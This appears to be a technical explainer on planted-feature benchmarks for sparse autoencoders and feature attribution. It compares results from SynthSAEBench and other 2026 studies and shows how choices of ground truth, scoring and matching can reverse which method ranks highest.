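# How the choice of ground truth in planted-feature benchmarks decides which interpretability method wins

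## What a planted-feature benchmark contains

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Many of its methods look for features, meaning properties of the input (such as "this word is a surname") that the network encodes in its internal numbers. A planted-feature benchmark tests such methods. Its designer puts known features into artificial data or a small model, runs a method on the result, and scores how well the method recovers them. The score depends on both the method and what the designer chose to count as the right answer, so that choice can decide which method scores highest.

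### Why researchers plant features

At every layer, a language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, its activation vector. Training determines these numbers and nobody records what they mean, so the model's true features are unknown and interpretability methods can't be checked against them directly. As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, researchers instead judge methods by proxies, such as how well a simple classifier performs on a method's output. These proxies can fail badly. Chanin tracked two widely used ones while training several interpretability tools and found that, at one common setting, both scores fell as training went on, so the untrained tool scored higher than the trained one.

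Artificial data removes that difficulty, since the designer knows every feature in it. An early interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested its method on toy data built from known directions before standard benchmarks existed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), whose benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 planted features, defend the practice as a lower bound, arguing that a method that fails on data built to satisfy its own assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is sound for methods that fail, but a method may pass only because the artificial data poses an easy version of the problem.

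### The linear generator

A planted feature can be a direction, an input variable or a rule. For methods that study activation vectors it is nearly always a direction, and the usual recipe adds up weighted directions:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b + noise

Here x is one sample, a vector of D numbers that stands in for an activation vector. Each dᵢ is a planted feature, usually a random vector of length 1, and the N vectors form the dictionary. The coefficient cᵢ is the strength of feature i in this sample, and it is zero when the feature is inactive. Most coefficients are zero in any one sample, and the average number of nonzero coefficients per sample is called the L0. The offset b is the same for every sample, while the noise changes from sample to sample.

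The number of planted directions, N, is normally larger than the number of dimensions, D. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, so the planted directions must overlap, a condition known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks pack features this way when the features are sparse, with some interference between them. The generator in effect produces data according to the "linear representation hypothesis". *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) states that hypothesis as a set of conditions: an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, the directions far outnumber the dimensions, they lie nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once.

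An invented sample, with three directions in two dimensions, shows the parts at work. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Features 1 and 3 are active, with coefficients 2 and 1. The offset is (0.5, 0.5) and the noise happens to be (0.02, −0.05). Then

x = 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5) + (0.02, −0.05) = (3.12, 1.25)

An interpretability method receives only the final pair of numbers. Even if it could remove the offset and the noise exactly, leaving (2.6, 0.8), it could not tell from this one sample which two features were active, because 2.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂ gives the same vector as the planted combination. Many samples together may distinguish the two explanations, if one consistently requires more active features than the other. The designer does not have to infer which features were active, because the designer planted them.

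Published generators use different settings for this recipe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) plants 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and switches each one on or off independently, with 20 active on average. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) plants between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plants 100 directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active in every sample, and adds an offset of adjustable size along a single coordinate. SynthSAEBench adds a small offset in a random direction. None of the four includes a separate noise term, so the interference comes from the overlap between directions that are active together.

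### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning is the task of running the generator backwards: given only the samples, find a set of directions, and for each sample a short list of coefficients, that rebuild the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the classical form of the problem. It is to choose a dictionary D and non-negative coefficients z that minimise

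Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over samples. R(z) is a penalty that grows as more or larger coefficients are used, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Classical algorithms are slow because they solve for each sample's coefficients separately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a single pass through a small network:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

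x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns the sample into a list of activations, one for each hidden unit or "latent". The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up the learned directions, which are the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its latent's activation. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where S is again a sparsity penalty. Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance, the share of the data's variance that x̂ captures: 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average sample.

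Good reconstruction and sparse latents don't show that the learned directions are the planted ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible input its own latent, reconstruct every input perfectly with one latent active at a time, and reveal no structure. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar result without infinite width. They analyse a simplified loss for very sparse data, in which each planted direction appears alone. That loss reaches zero exactly when the encoder and decoder together return every planted direction unchanged. With more latents than planted features, many different weight settings do this, some of which contain none of the planted directions. Training can also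 stall before the loss reaches zero. In their smallest example, with two planted features and two latents, one latent fires for both features and the other never fires, yet no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces the error. The main reason to want known ground truth is that the training loss can't show whether the learned features are correct.

The SAE variants that benchmarks compare differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original kind uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalises how strongly features activate as well as how many are active. For one active feature of strength c whose direction the SAE already has, minimising (c − z)² + λz over the activation z, where λ is the weight of the penalty, gives z = c − λ/2 if c exceeds λ/2 and zero otherwise. Any feature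 above that threshold therefore gets an activation that is too small by λ/2, however strong the feature is.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted to language models, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations in each sample, which fixes the L0 directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened this rule by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n samples, so that some samples can use more latents than others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch.

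*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold. Its JumpReLU function sets anything below the threshold to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. The penalty counts active latents instead of summing their strengths, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

The remaining two variants change more than the cut-off. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group containing them must do so, and so on up to the full set. General features therefore tend to end up in the early latents and specific ones in the later latents. The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues selects its latents one at a time, each to fit the part of the input that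 the earlier ones have not reconstructed.

Hindupur and colleagues argue that each of these designs suits some arrangements of concepts better than others. In their analysis, ReLU and JumpReLU work well when a flat boundary can separate one concept from the rest, whereas TopK assumes that concepts differ by angle and that each needs the same number of latents. If they are right, the way a benchmark designer arranges planted features in the data also determines which variant starts with an advantage.

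### Feature attribution

In feature attribution, "feature" instead means an input variable of a model, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of patient records. An attribution method scores each variable's importance to a given prediction. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one variable changes slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies that rate by the variable's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the variable's real and baseline values. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, using its weights as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change in the output when a variable is added, over all the orders in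 which the variables could be added.

These definitions are not equivalent, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations for the same prediction. An ordinary model comes with no ground truth to settle the disagreement, so benchmark designers plant one. They might create data with twenty input variables, let only the third and seventh determine the target, train a model on the data, and check whether a method gives those two the highest scores.

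### What the construction fixes and what the designer decides

Once a generator has run, some facts about its output are true under any scoring rule. These include exactly which directions the random draw produced and, in the invented sample above, that the coefficient of feature 2 was zero. Anyone with the designer's files can check them.

Benchmark designers choose whether to score a method on the directions, on the samples in which each feature was active, or on the exact strengths. A method can do well on one and poorly on another, so this choice affects whether it appears to have found the features. Choi and colleagues measured the difference for a ReLU SAE on their smallest dictionary. Its learned directions matched the planted ones almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 (1 means identical directions). Its activations were less accurate, correlating with the planted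 coefficients at 0.833. When they kept the learned directions and solved for the coefficients of each sample separately, the correlation rose to 0.975.

A choice of this kind, about what counts as the true answer or how to score closeness to it, is a ground-truth convention. Changing only the convention can change which of two methods scores higher, which is called a ranking reversal. The invented sample with offset and noise removed, (2.6, 0.8), gives a small example. Both methods are given the correct directions and need only supply the coefficients. A bare TopK encoder with k = 2 measures how far the sample extends along each direction, gets 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, and keeps features 1 and 3. Those are the right features, but their coefficients are too large, so the reconstruction is (3.92, 1.76). Matching Pursuit settles on 2.6 of d₁ and 0.8 of d₂, which reconstructs the sample perfectly but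 gets one of the two features wrong. Matching Pursuit therefore wins if methods are scored on reconstruction, and TopK wins if they are scored on naming the active features. A trained TopK encoder could correct its coefficients, so this example doesn't show which method is better in general.

Scoring conventions also determine what a perfect score means. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin's audit includes a "perfect oracle", an artificial SAE that holds the first 4,096 of the 16,384 planted directions and reports their coefficients exactly. It scores 1.0 on both of the benchmark's ground-truth measures because both average over the SAE's latents, but it recovers only a quarter of the planted features. Averaging over latents is a defensible choice, since nobody expects an SAE to hold more features than it has latents.

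Real models give little guidance on such decisions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that they cannot know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap, for the same reason that anyone needs a synthetic benchmark in the first place. Choi and colleagues suspect that differences in these settings explain why some earlier studies reported that SAEs recover planted features and others that they fail. Choices about the generator therefore belong with the conventions as much as choices about scoring do, since they settle what the true answer will be. The main ones are these:

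1. How to pair learned directions with planted ones, and how close a pair must be to count as a match.
2. Whether every planted feature counts equally, or frequent and strong features count for more.
3. How the coefficients vary, and how many features are active in a sample.
4. How much noise the data contain, and how far the planted directions overlap.
5. Which coordinates the features live in. Stretching some axes loses no information, yet Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, found that it can reverse which version of the data an SAE learns best from.
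6. Whether the planted truth is a flat list of directions or has structure, such as a hierarchy, clusters or subspaces of several dimensions.
7. For attribution, whether an important variable is one associated with the target or one that influences the model. The two come apart for a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that a model still uses to cancel noise in another input.
8. Whether the true importance of a variable is its weight in the rule or its contribution to one particular prediction.
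9. Whether it is enough to plant a feature in the data, or the designer must also show that the trained model uses it.

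## Two 2026 benchmarks that rank sparse autoencoders differently

In 2026 two research groups planted known directions in artificial data, trained several SAE variants on it and compared how well each recovered the directions. Korznikov and colleagues found TopK far ahead of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, using SynthSAEBench, found that Matryoshka learned the best latents and that Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstructions. A third group has since reused SynthSAEBench with wider SAEs and got a ranking that differs from both.

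### TopK's lead on independent features

Earlier toy experiments mostly planted about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues considered that too easy and planted 32 times as many features as dimensions, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They drew the strength of each active feature from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1, so it is always positive and usually not far from 1.

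They made two versions of the data, each with about 20 features active per sample. In the constant version, every feature is active in 0.625% of samples. In the variable version, the frequencies are log-uniform, so each tenfold range of frequency holds the same number of features. The most common feature is active in about 6% of samples, the rarest in about one in 300,000, and half of the features in fewer than one in 2,200.

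The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each planted feature, and a target L0 of 20. Nobody could choose these settings so well for a real model. A planted feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

On the constant version, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 planted features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only 3, although both explained about 67% of the variance. On the variable version, TopK fell to 43%. The other three variants recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and explained about 71% of the variance.

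The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because the two have the same weights and differ only in whether the L0 of 20 applies to every sample or to the average. The data should favour BatchTopK, since the true number of active features varies from sample to sample. That number is exactly 20 in only about one sample in eleven, according to a binomial calculation that is not in the paper. TopK therefore used the wrong number of latents on most samples and still recovered nearly everything.

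The choice of variants also affected the paper's main claim. In the first version, Korznikov and colleagues covered only BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the main experiment and concluded in the abstract that SAEs "fail at their core task". In the abstract they published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they limited the claim to "three out of four" architectures.

### Matryoshka's lead on structured features

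Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted data that look more like a language model's activations. SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are very common and most are rare. The most common feature is active in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. Feature strengths follow a normal distribution cut off at zero, whose mean falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.

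About two-thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root feature, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a given parent can be active at a time. Because these rules switch many children off, the generator raises their initial probabilities to compensate. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's, a setting known as parent scaling. The features also have weak random correlations with one another. The average sample has 34 active features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most frequent.

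The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because the authors expect a real language model to contain more features than any SAE has latents. They trained five variants on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, and repeated every run from five random starting points. Besides explained variance they used two scores that need the ground truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between learned and planted directions after the best one-to-one pairing. The F1 score measures how well a latent's firing predicts the firing of the planted feature nearest to it, balancing false alarms against misses. At an L0 of 25, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages:

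| SAE variant | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Within this single benchmark, changing only the score reverses the order of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Matryoshka has the best F1 and MCC but comes fourth on explained variance. Matching Pursuit has the best explained variance and the worst F1, so a researcher who could see only the reconstructions would choose the variant whose latents detect features least reliably.

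Matryoshka's lead on MCC also depends on the chosen sparsity. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK scores slightly higher (0.753 to 0.746), although Matryoshka still has the best F1. The paper attributes Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents, which never or almost never fire, rather than to its design. Matryoshka's general advantage held under most of the tested changes to the generator.

None of the variants came close to a perfect score. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the data contain enough information to detect these features.

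### How the two designs differ

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Planted directions | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Average overlap with the nearest other direction | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| Active features per sample | 20 | 34 |
| Active features per 100 dimensions | 20 | 4.4 |
| Frequencies | equal, or log-uniform over a 20,000-fold range | Zipf, over an 800-fold range |
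| Dependence between features | none | trees, mutually exclusive children, weak correlations |
| SAE width | 3,200, equal to the planted number | 4,096, a quarter of the planted number |
| SAE L0 | 20, matched to the data | 15 to 45 |
| Variants in the main comparison | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | ReLU with L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit |
| Main ground-truth score | share of planted features recovered above cosine 0.8 | MCC and F1, averaged over latents or matched pairs |
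| Best recovery | TopK | Matryoshka |

The overlap of 0.36 and the figures per 100 dimensions are illustrative calculations that appear in neither paper. They suggest that the smaller dataset is more crowded. It has fewer features, but each has a closer neighbour, and about four and a half times as many are active per dimension.

The two studies conflict less directly than their headline results suggest. Plain TopK won in one study but was not tested in the other, and only SynthSAEBench included Matching Pursuit. Of the three variants that both groups tested, Matryoshka did clearly best on SynthSAEBench, while all three did about equally badly on the independent features. The studies also used different generators, SAE widths, scores and training, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these caused the difference in results.

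### TopK on SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues removed one of these differences by running their four variants on SynthSAEBench with the hyperparameters from their own experiment. They scored each variant by mean maximum cosine similarity, which averages the cosine similarity of the best match for each direction. With k set to 20, TopK scored 0.644, JumpReLU 0.441, BatchTopK 0.322 and Matryoshka 0.309. With k set to 100, the order was the same, but TopK led JumpReLU by more, 0.825 to 0.499.

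TopK's advantage therefore does not require features to be independent or equally frequent. This fits poorly with the authors' suggestion that its lead on synthetic data is "an artifact of that simplified setup". They base this on the language model Gemma-2-2B, where a trained TopK SAE did little better than versions with some weights frozen at random values. That result is reason to doubt that the advantage carries over to real models, but it doesn't explain why TopK wins on two quite different generators.

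The rerun is also hard to reconcile with the published SynthSAEBench results. At an L0 of 20, the two groups' BatchTopK SAEs had almost the same explained variance (0.799 and 0.789) but very different recovery scores (0.322 and 0.753). Some of this gap may come from how the scores were averaged. If an SAE has 4,096 latents that each match a different planted feature at 0.75, the other 12,288 features have no latent of their own, and their nearest latent would have a similarity of only about 0.14 by chance. Averaging over all the planted features then gives a score of about 0.29, by a rough calculation that neither group published. But TopK could not have reached 0.825 under that rule with so few latents, because each latent would have to lie close to about four nearly perpendicular directions. The rerun therefore either used many more latents or averaged differently, and in both cases BatchTopK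 seems to have recovered less than it did for other groups.

TopK also did well in a much smaller experiment, which shows how much its performance can depend on k. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a small network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper measures how many of those 22 features SAEs with 128 latents recover, using a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 in each of three runs, while an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered 77% on average. When k rose to 13, TopK recovered only 11%, even though its reconstruction error fell by a factor of more than 30. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, but it raises the possibility that TopK owed part of its 99.9% to a well-chosen k. On SynthSAEBench, however, TopK scored better at k = 100, about three times the true L0, than at k = 20.

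### SynthSAEBench with one latent per planted feature

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Chanin, October 2026) tests a new method, BeFOND, on SynthSAEBench. BeFOND has no encoder. For each sample, it estimates the probability that each latent is active, then repeatedly revises these estimates. If one latent already accounts for part of the sample, BeFOND lowers the evidence for other latents that overlap with it.

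BeFOND also changes how the SAE learns the directions. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is active in a fraction p of samples produces a correction proportional to p, so the SAE learns rare features slowly. BeFOND's update divides this factor out. The authors prove that, under simplifying assumptions, common and rare features then approach their correct directions at the same rate.

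The group turned parent scaling off and averaged F1 over the planted features instead of the latents. In their main comparison, they gave every SAE 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature. In a separate experiment, they kept the recommended width of 4,096. The table compares the MCC values from these runs with the original values. The figures for width 4,096 without parent scaling are averages of the three runs that the paper lists.

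| SAE variant | Original benchmark, width 4,096, L0 25 | Parent scaling off, width 4,096 | Parent scaling off, width 16,384 | Same, with retuned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.841 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.812 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.483 | 0.861 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.813 | not retuned |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.604 | 0.602 | 0.651 | not retuned |
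| BeFOND | not tested | 0.812 | 0.898 | not retuned |

Turning off parent scaling hardly changes the order of the older variants at width 4,096, where only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which were almost level, swap places. At width 16,384 the order changes completely, with Matching Pursuit rising from fourth among the five older variants to first and the simple L1 design overtaking Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Width is the main difference between these two sets of runs, though the sparsity targets may also differ. A wider SAE also changes what MCC measures, because the average then includes rare features as well as common ones.

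Dead latents explain much of the reversal. At width 4,096, none of the older variants had more than 54 dead latents. At width 16,384, JumpReLU had about 8,100, Matryoshka 5,200 and BatchTopK 1,700, while Matching Pursuit had two. If a dead latent matches a planted direction no better than chance, at about 0.15, then JumpReLU's remaining latents must average about 0.81, the same as Matching Pursuit's overall score. The same calculation, which is illustrative and not in the paper, gives only about 0.58 for BatchTopK, so many of its live latents had also learned poor directions.

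Vafaii and colleagues then retrained three of the older variants with recipes meant to keep latents active. For BatchTopK, the recipe reserves a place for each latent's strongest activation in a batch before filling the remaining places, so every latent receives some training. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the recipe periodically points inactive latents at the part of the data the SAE fails to reconstruct. All three also got a new sparsity target and a learning rate that declines towards the end of training.

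JumpReLU gained the most from retuning, moving from the lowest MCC among the older variants to the highest. Matryoshka also passed Matching Pursuit, and BatchTopK matched it. On F1, JumpReLU scored 0.849, Matryoshka 0.835, Matching Pursuit 0.783 and BatchTopK 0.683, so the order was the same but BatchTopK stayed well behind Matching Pursuit. Each retuned score comes from a single run, but the gains are far larger than the differences between repeated runs of the original recipes.

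BeFOND stayed ahead of all of them, with an F1 of 0.970. Its inventors chose its settings for this benchmark, and their implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. The changes in ranking among the older variants are more informative about benchmark design, because in these runs a different width or training recipe reordered them even though the methods themselves were the same.

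### Whether BatchTopK fails because of its training

Retuning raised BatchTopK's MCC from 0.53 to 0.81 with the same data and width. This is the best evidence that its poor recovery comes from training rather than a limit on what the design can represent. It isn't conclusive, because the selection rule during training, the learning-rate schedule and the target L0 all changed together.

The rerun by Korznikov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On SynthSAEBench with k = 20, TopK's explained variance was 0.897 and BatchTopK's was 0.799. Both variants learn by reducing reconstruction error and have weights of the same shape, so BatchTopK could have held the directions that TopK found. It would probably have reconstructed the data better with them, though its selection rule might have used them less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that many "dead" latents in their BatchTopK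 and Matryoshka SAEs did fire occasionally, and took this as a sign that training had settled in a poor local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves.

Slow learning of rare features can't be the whole explanation. Vafaii and colleagues analyse Adam, the optimiser that many common SAEs use, in a simplified setting where the true activations are known. There, the slowest direction takes at least √(p_max/p_min) times as long to learn as the fastest, where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest feature frequencies. This factor is about 140 for the log-uniform frequencies of Korznikov and colleagues. In their constant version, all features are equally frequent, so the factor from frequency is 1, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 features.

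The encoders' design may also be a cause. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when planted directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the input can't in general give the exact probability that a feature is active. The three variants that failed on the independent features, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, all work this way after training. TopK is exempt, because whether one of its latents fires depends on the values of all the others. But the proof assumes that features are either on or off, with Gaussian noise, and it applies to detecting features, not learning their directions. It also sets no lower bound on the error. The retuned SAEs have the same limitation and still reached an MCC between 0.81 and 0.86, so the limitation alone can't explain a recovery of 3 in 3,200.

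Vafaii and colleagues did not include plain TopK in their comparison, so its lead has not been tested against the retuned variants. They also did not run the retuned BatchTopK on the constant-frequency data, which would be the most direct test of whether training caused the failure there.

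## Matching learned directions to planted ones

A trained SAE's latents are in arbitrary order, so their positions don't show which latent matches which planted feature. To score the learned directions, a benchmark designer has to measure how similar they are to the planted ones, decide which latents to pair with which features, and combine the pairs' similarities into one number. Each step allows several reasonable choices, and some of these choices change which SAE scores higher.

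### Cosine similarity and its sign

Suppose the designer planted N directions, d₁ to d_N, and the SAE has L latents with decoder directions w₁ to w_L. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

sᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute value, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction to a planted feature also scores 1.

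Whether the sign of the cosine similarity matters depends on the coefficients. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero, so they are negative as often as positive. dᵢ and −dᵢ then describe the data equally well, so only the absolute value of the similarity makes sense. An SAE whose activations can't be negative also needs two latents for each such feature, one for each sign.

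Both 2026 benchmarks use coefficients that are never negative, so −dᵢ is a wrong answer. An SAE could still learn −dᵢ if its decoder offset added feature i to every reconstruction and a latent subtracted it whenever the feature was absent. That latent would have an absolute cosine of 1 but fire only in samples without the feature. On SynthSAEBench, even the most common feature is active in only 40% of samples, so the latent would have to fire in at least 60%, making the SAE less sparse than if it had learned dᵢ. Using absolute rather than signed cosine is therefore unlikely to affect rankings there.

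### Pairing latents with features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took the nearest latent to each planted feature and averaged the similarities. They called the result mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

This rule lets several features share a latent and doesn't penalize surplus latents. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, recovery stayed almost complete when the SAE had up to eight times as many latents as planted features. That is reassuring if extra latents are harmless, but less so for someone studying a real model, who can't tell the surplus latents from the correct ones.

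The search can also run the other way, from each latent to its nearest planted feature:

mean over latents = (1/L) Σⱼ maxᵢ |sᵢⱼ|

Here the score includes every latent, but a planted feature that no latent has learned does not lower it. The two searches generally give different results. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes the same asymmetry between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, where one search produces 768 similarities and the other 1,536.

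An SAE can also get a high mean over latents by learning the same feature many times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check for this with a separate score:

uniqueness = (number of different planted features that are nearest to some latent) / L

MCC rules out sharing altogether, because it pairs latents and features one to one. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the largest total similarity:

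MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |sᵢⱼ|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in that pairing

When an SAE has no more latents than there are planted features, its MCC can't exceed its mean over latents, because no latent's match can be closer than its nearest feature. The two scores are equal if every latent has a different nearest feature, so a gap between them is a sign of duplicate latents.

Finally, the recovery rate counts the planted features whose nearest latent passes a threshold t:

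recovery(t) = (1/N) × (number of features i with maxⱼ sᵢⱼ > t)

The table applies these scores to four invented SAEs, with 16,384 planted directions in a 768-dimensional space, as in SynthSAEBench. All the figures are illustrative calculations that use absolute cosines.

| Invented SAE | MMCS | Mean over latents | MCC | Uniqueness | Recovery above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 latents, each equal to a different planted direction | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
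| 4,096 copies of one planted direction | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 0.006% |
| 16,384 latents, each at 0.85 to a different planted direction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 100% |
| All 16,384 planted directions plus 16,384 random ones | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

The 4,096 copies get a perfect mean over latents, and a sparsity limit wouldn't necessarily exclude them. If the copied feature were active in 0.6% of samples, the copies would have an average L0 of about 25, which is ordinary for this benchmark. MCC and uniqueness both reveal the duplication.

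MCC has a different weakness, which is that the choice of denominator can change which SAE wins. Dividing by the smaller of the two dictionary sizes gives the SAE with 4,096 correct directions a perfect score, as the oracle got in Chanin's audit. Dividing by N instead would give it 0.25. The SAE with 16,384 approximate directions scores 0.85 either way, so it wins only when the denominator is N.

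This reversal can happen only between SAEs of different widths, such as 4,096 and 16,384 latents. When SAEs have equal width, changing the denominator multiplies every score by the same constant, which doesn't change their order. The original SynthSAEBench ranking is therefore unaffected, because every SAE in it had 4,096 latents.

### One number from many similarities

Two researchers can agree on which learned direction to pair with each planted one and still disagree about which method wins. In an invented example with four planted features, method A matches two with a similarity of 1 and two with a similarity of 0.5, while method B matches all four at 0.78. Method B wins on mean similarity, 0.78 to 0.75, but method A wins if the score is the number of features matched above 0.9.

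| Score | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.75 | 0.78 | B |
| Worst similarity | 0.50 | 0.78 | B |
| Mean squared similarity | 0.625 | 0.608 | A |
| Recovery above 0.7 | 50% | 100% | B |
| Recovery above 0.8 | 50% | 0% | A |
| Recovery above 0.9 | 50% | 0% | A |

The mean and the worst case both have precedents in older work on dictionary learning. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) reports the largest distance between a planted direction and its learned counterpart, and a normalised distance between the whole dictionaries. For directions of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, so both measures also favour B.

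Which method is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone who plans to label or edit individual features would probably prefer A, because its two exact latents can be used as they are, while each of B's latents has 39% of its squared length orthogonal to its feature. But B at least roughly captures all four features, whereas A largely misses two.

When no similarity is negative, the mean similarity equals the recovery rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For A, recovery is 100% up to a threshold of 0.5 and 50% from there to 1, so the average is 0.75. For B, recovery is 100% up to 0.78 and zero above that, so the average is 0.78.

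If one method recovers at least as many features as another at every threshold, it cannot rank lower at a different threshold or when scored by the mean. If the two recovery curves cross, as they do here at 0.78, the winner depends on which threshold the designer chooses. Publishing the full curves would show readers whether they cross.

### Thresholds from 0.99 to 0.7

Early tests of dictionary learning were much stricter than current ones. The 2006 paper that introduced K-SVD, an influential algorithm, planted 50 directions in 20 dimensions and looked for the closest learned direction to each. It counted a planted direction as recovered if the absolute cosine between the two was above 0.99.

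*Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) reused this test and called the share of successes the dictionary recovery rate. *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014) also used 0.99, again with 50 directions in 20 dimensions. With only 200 training samples, its new algorithm recovered 40% of the planted directions, while K-SVD and another algorithm recovered less than 20%.

*Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) kept a similarity of 0.99 as the standard for success but also reported the share of directions above 0.90. It described those directions as potentially recoverable with more samples or more training. By that field's conventions, a direction with a similarity of 0.90 was therefore close to being recovered but did not yet count as a success.

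Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used the average similarity in 2022. Later SAE work uses lower thresholds. For each threshold, the table gives the largest angle allowed and the share of a latent's squared length that must lie along the planted direction.

| Threshold | Largest angle | Share of squared length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | *ℓ1-K-SVD* |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* |
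| 0.8 | 37° | 64% | Korznikov and colleagues |
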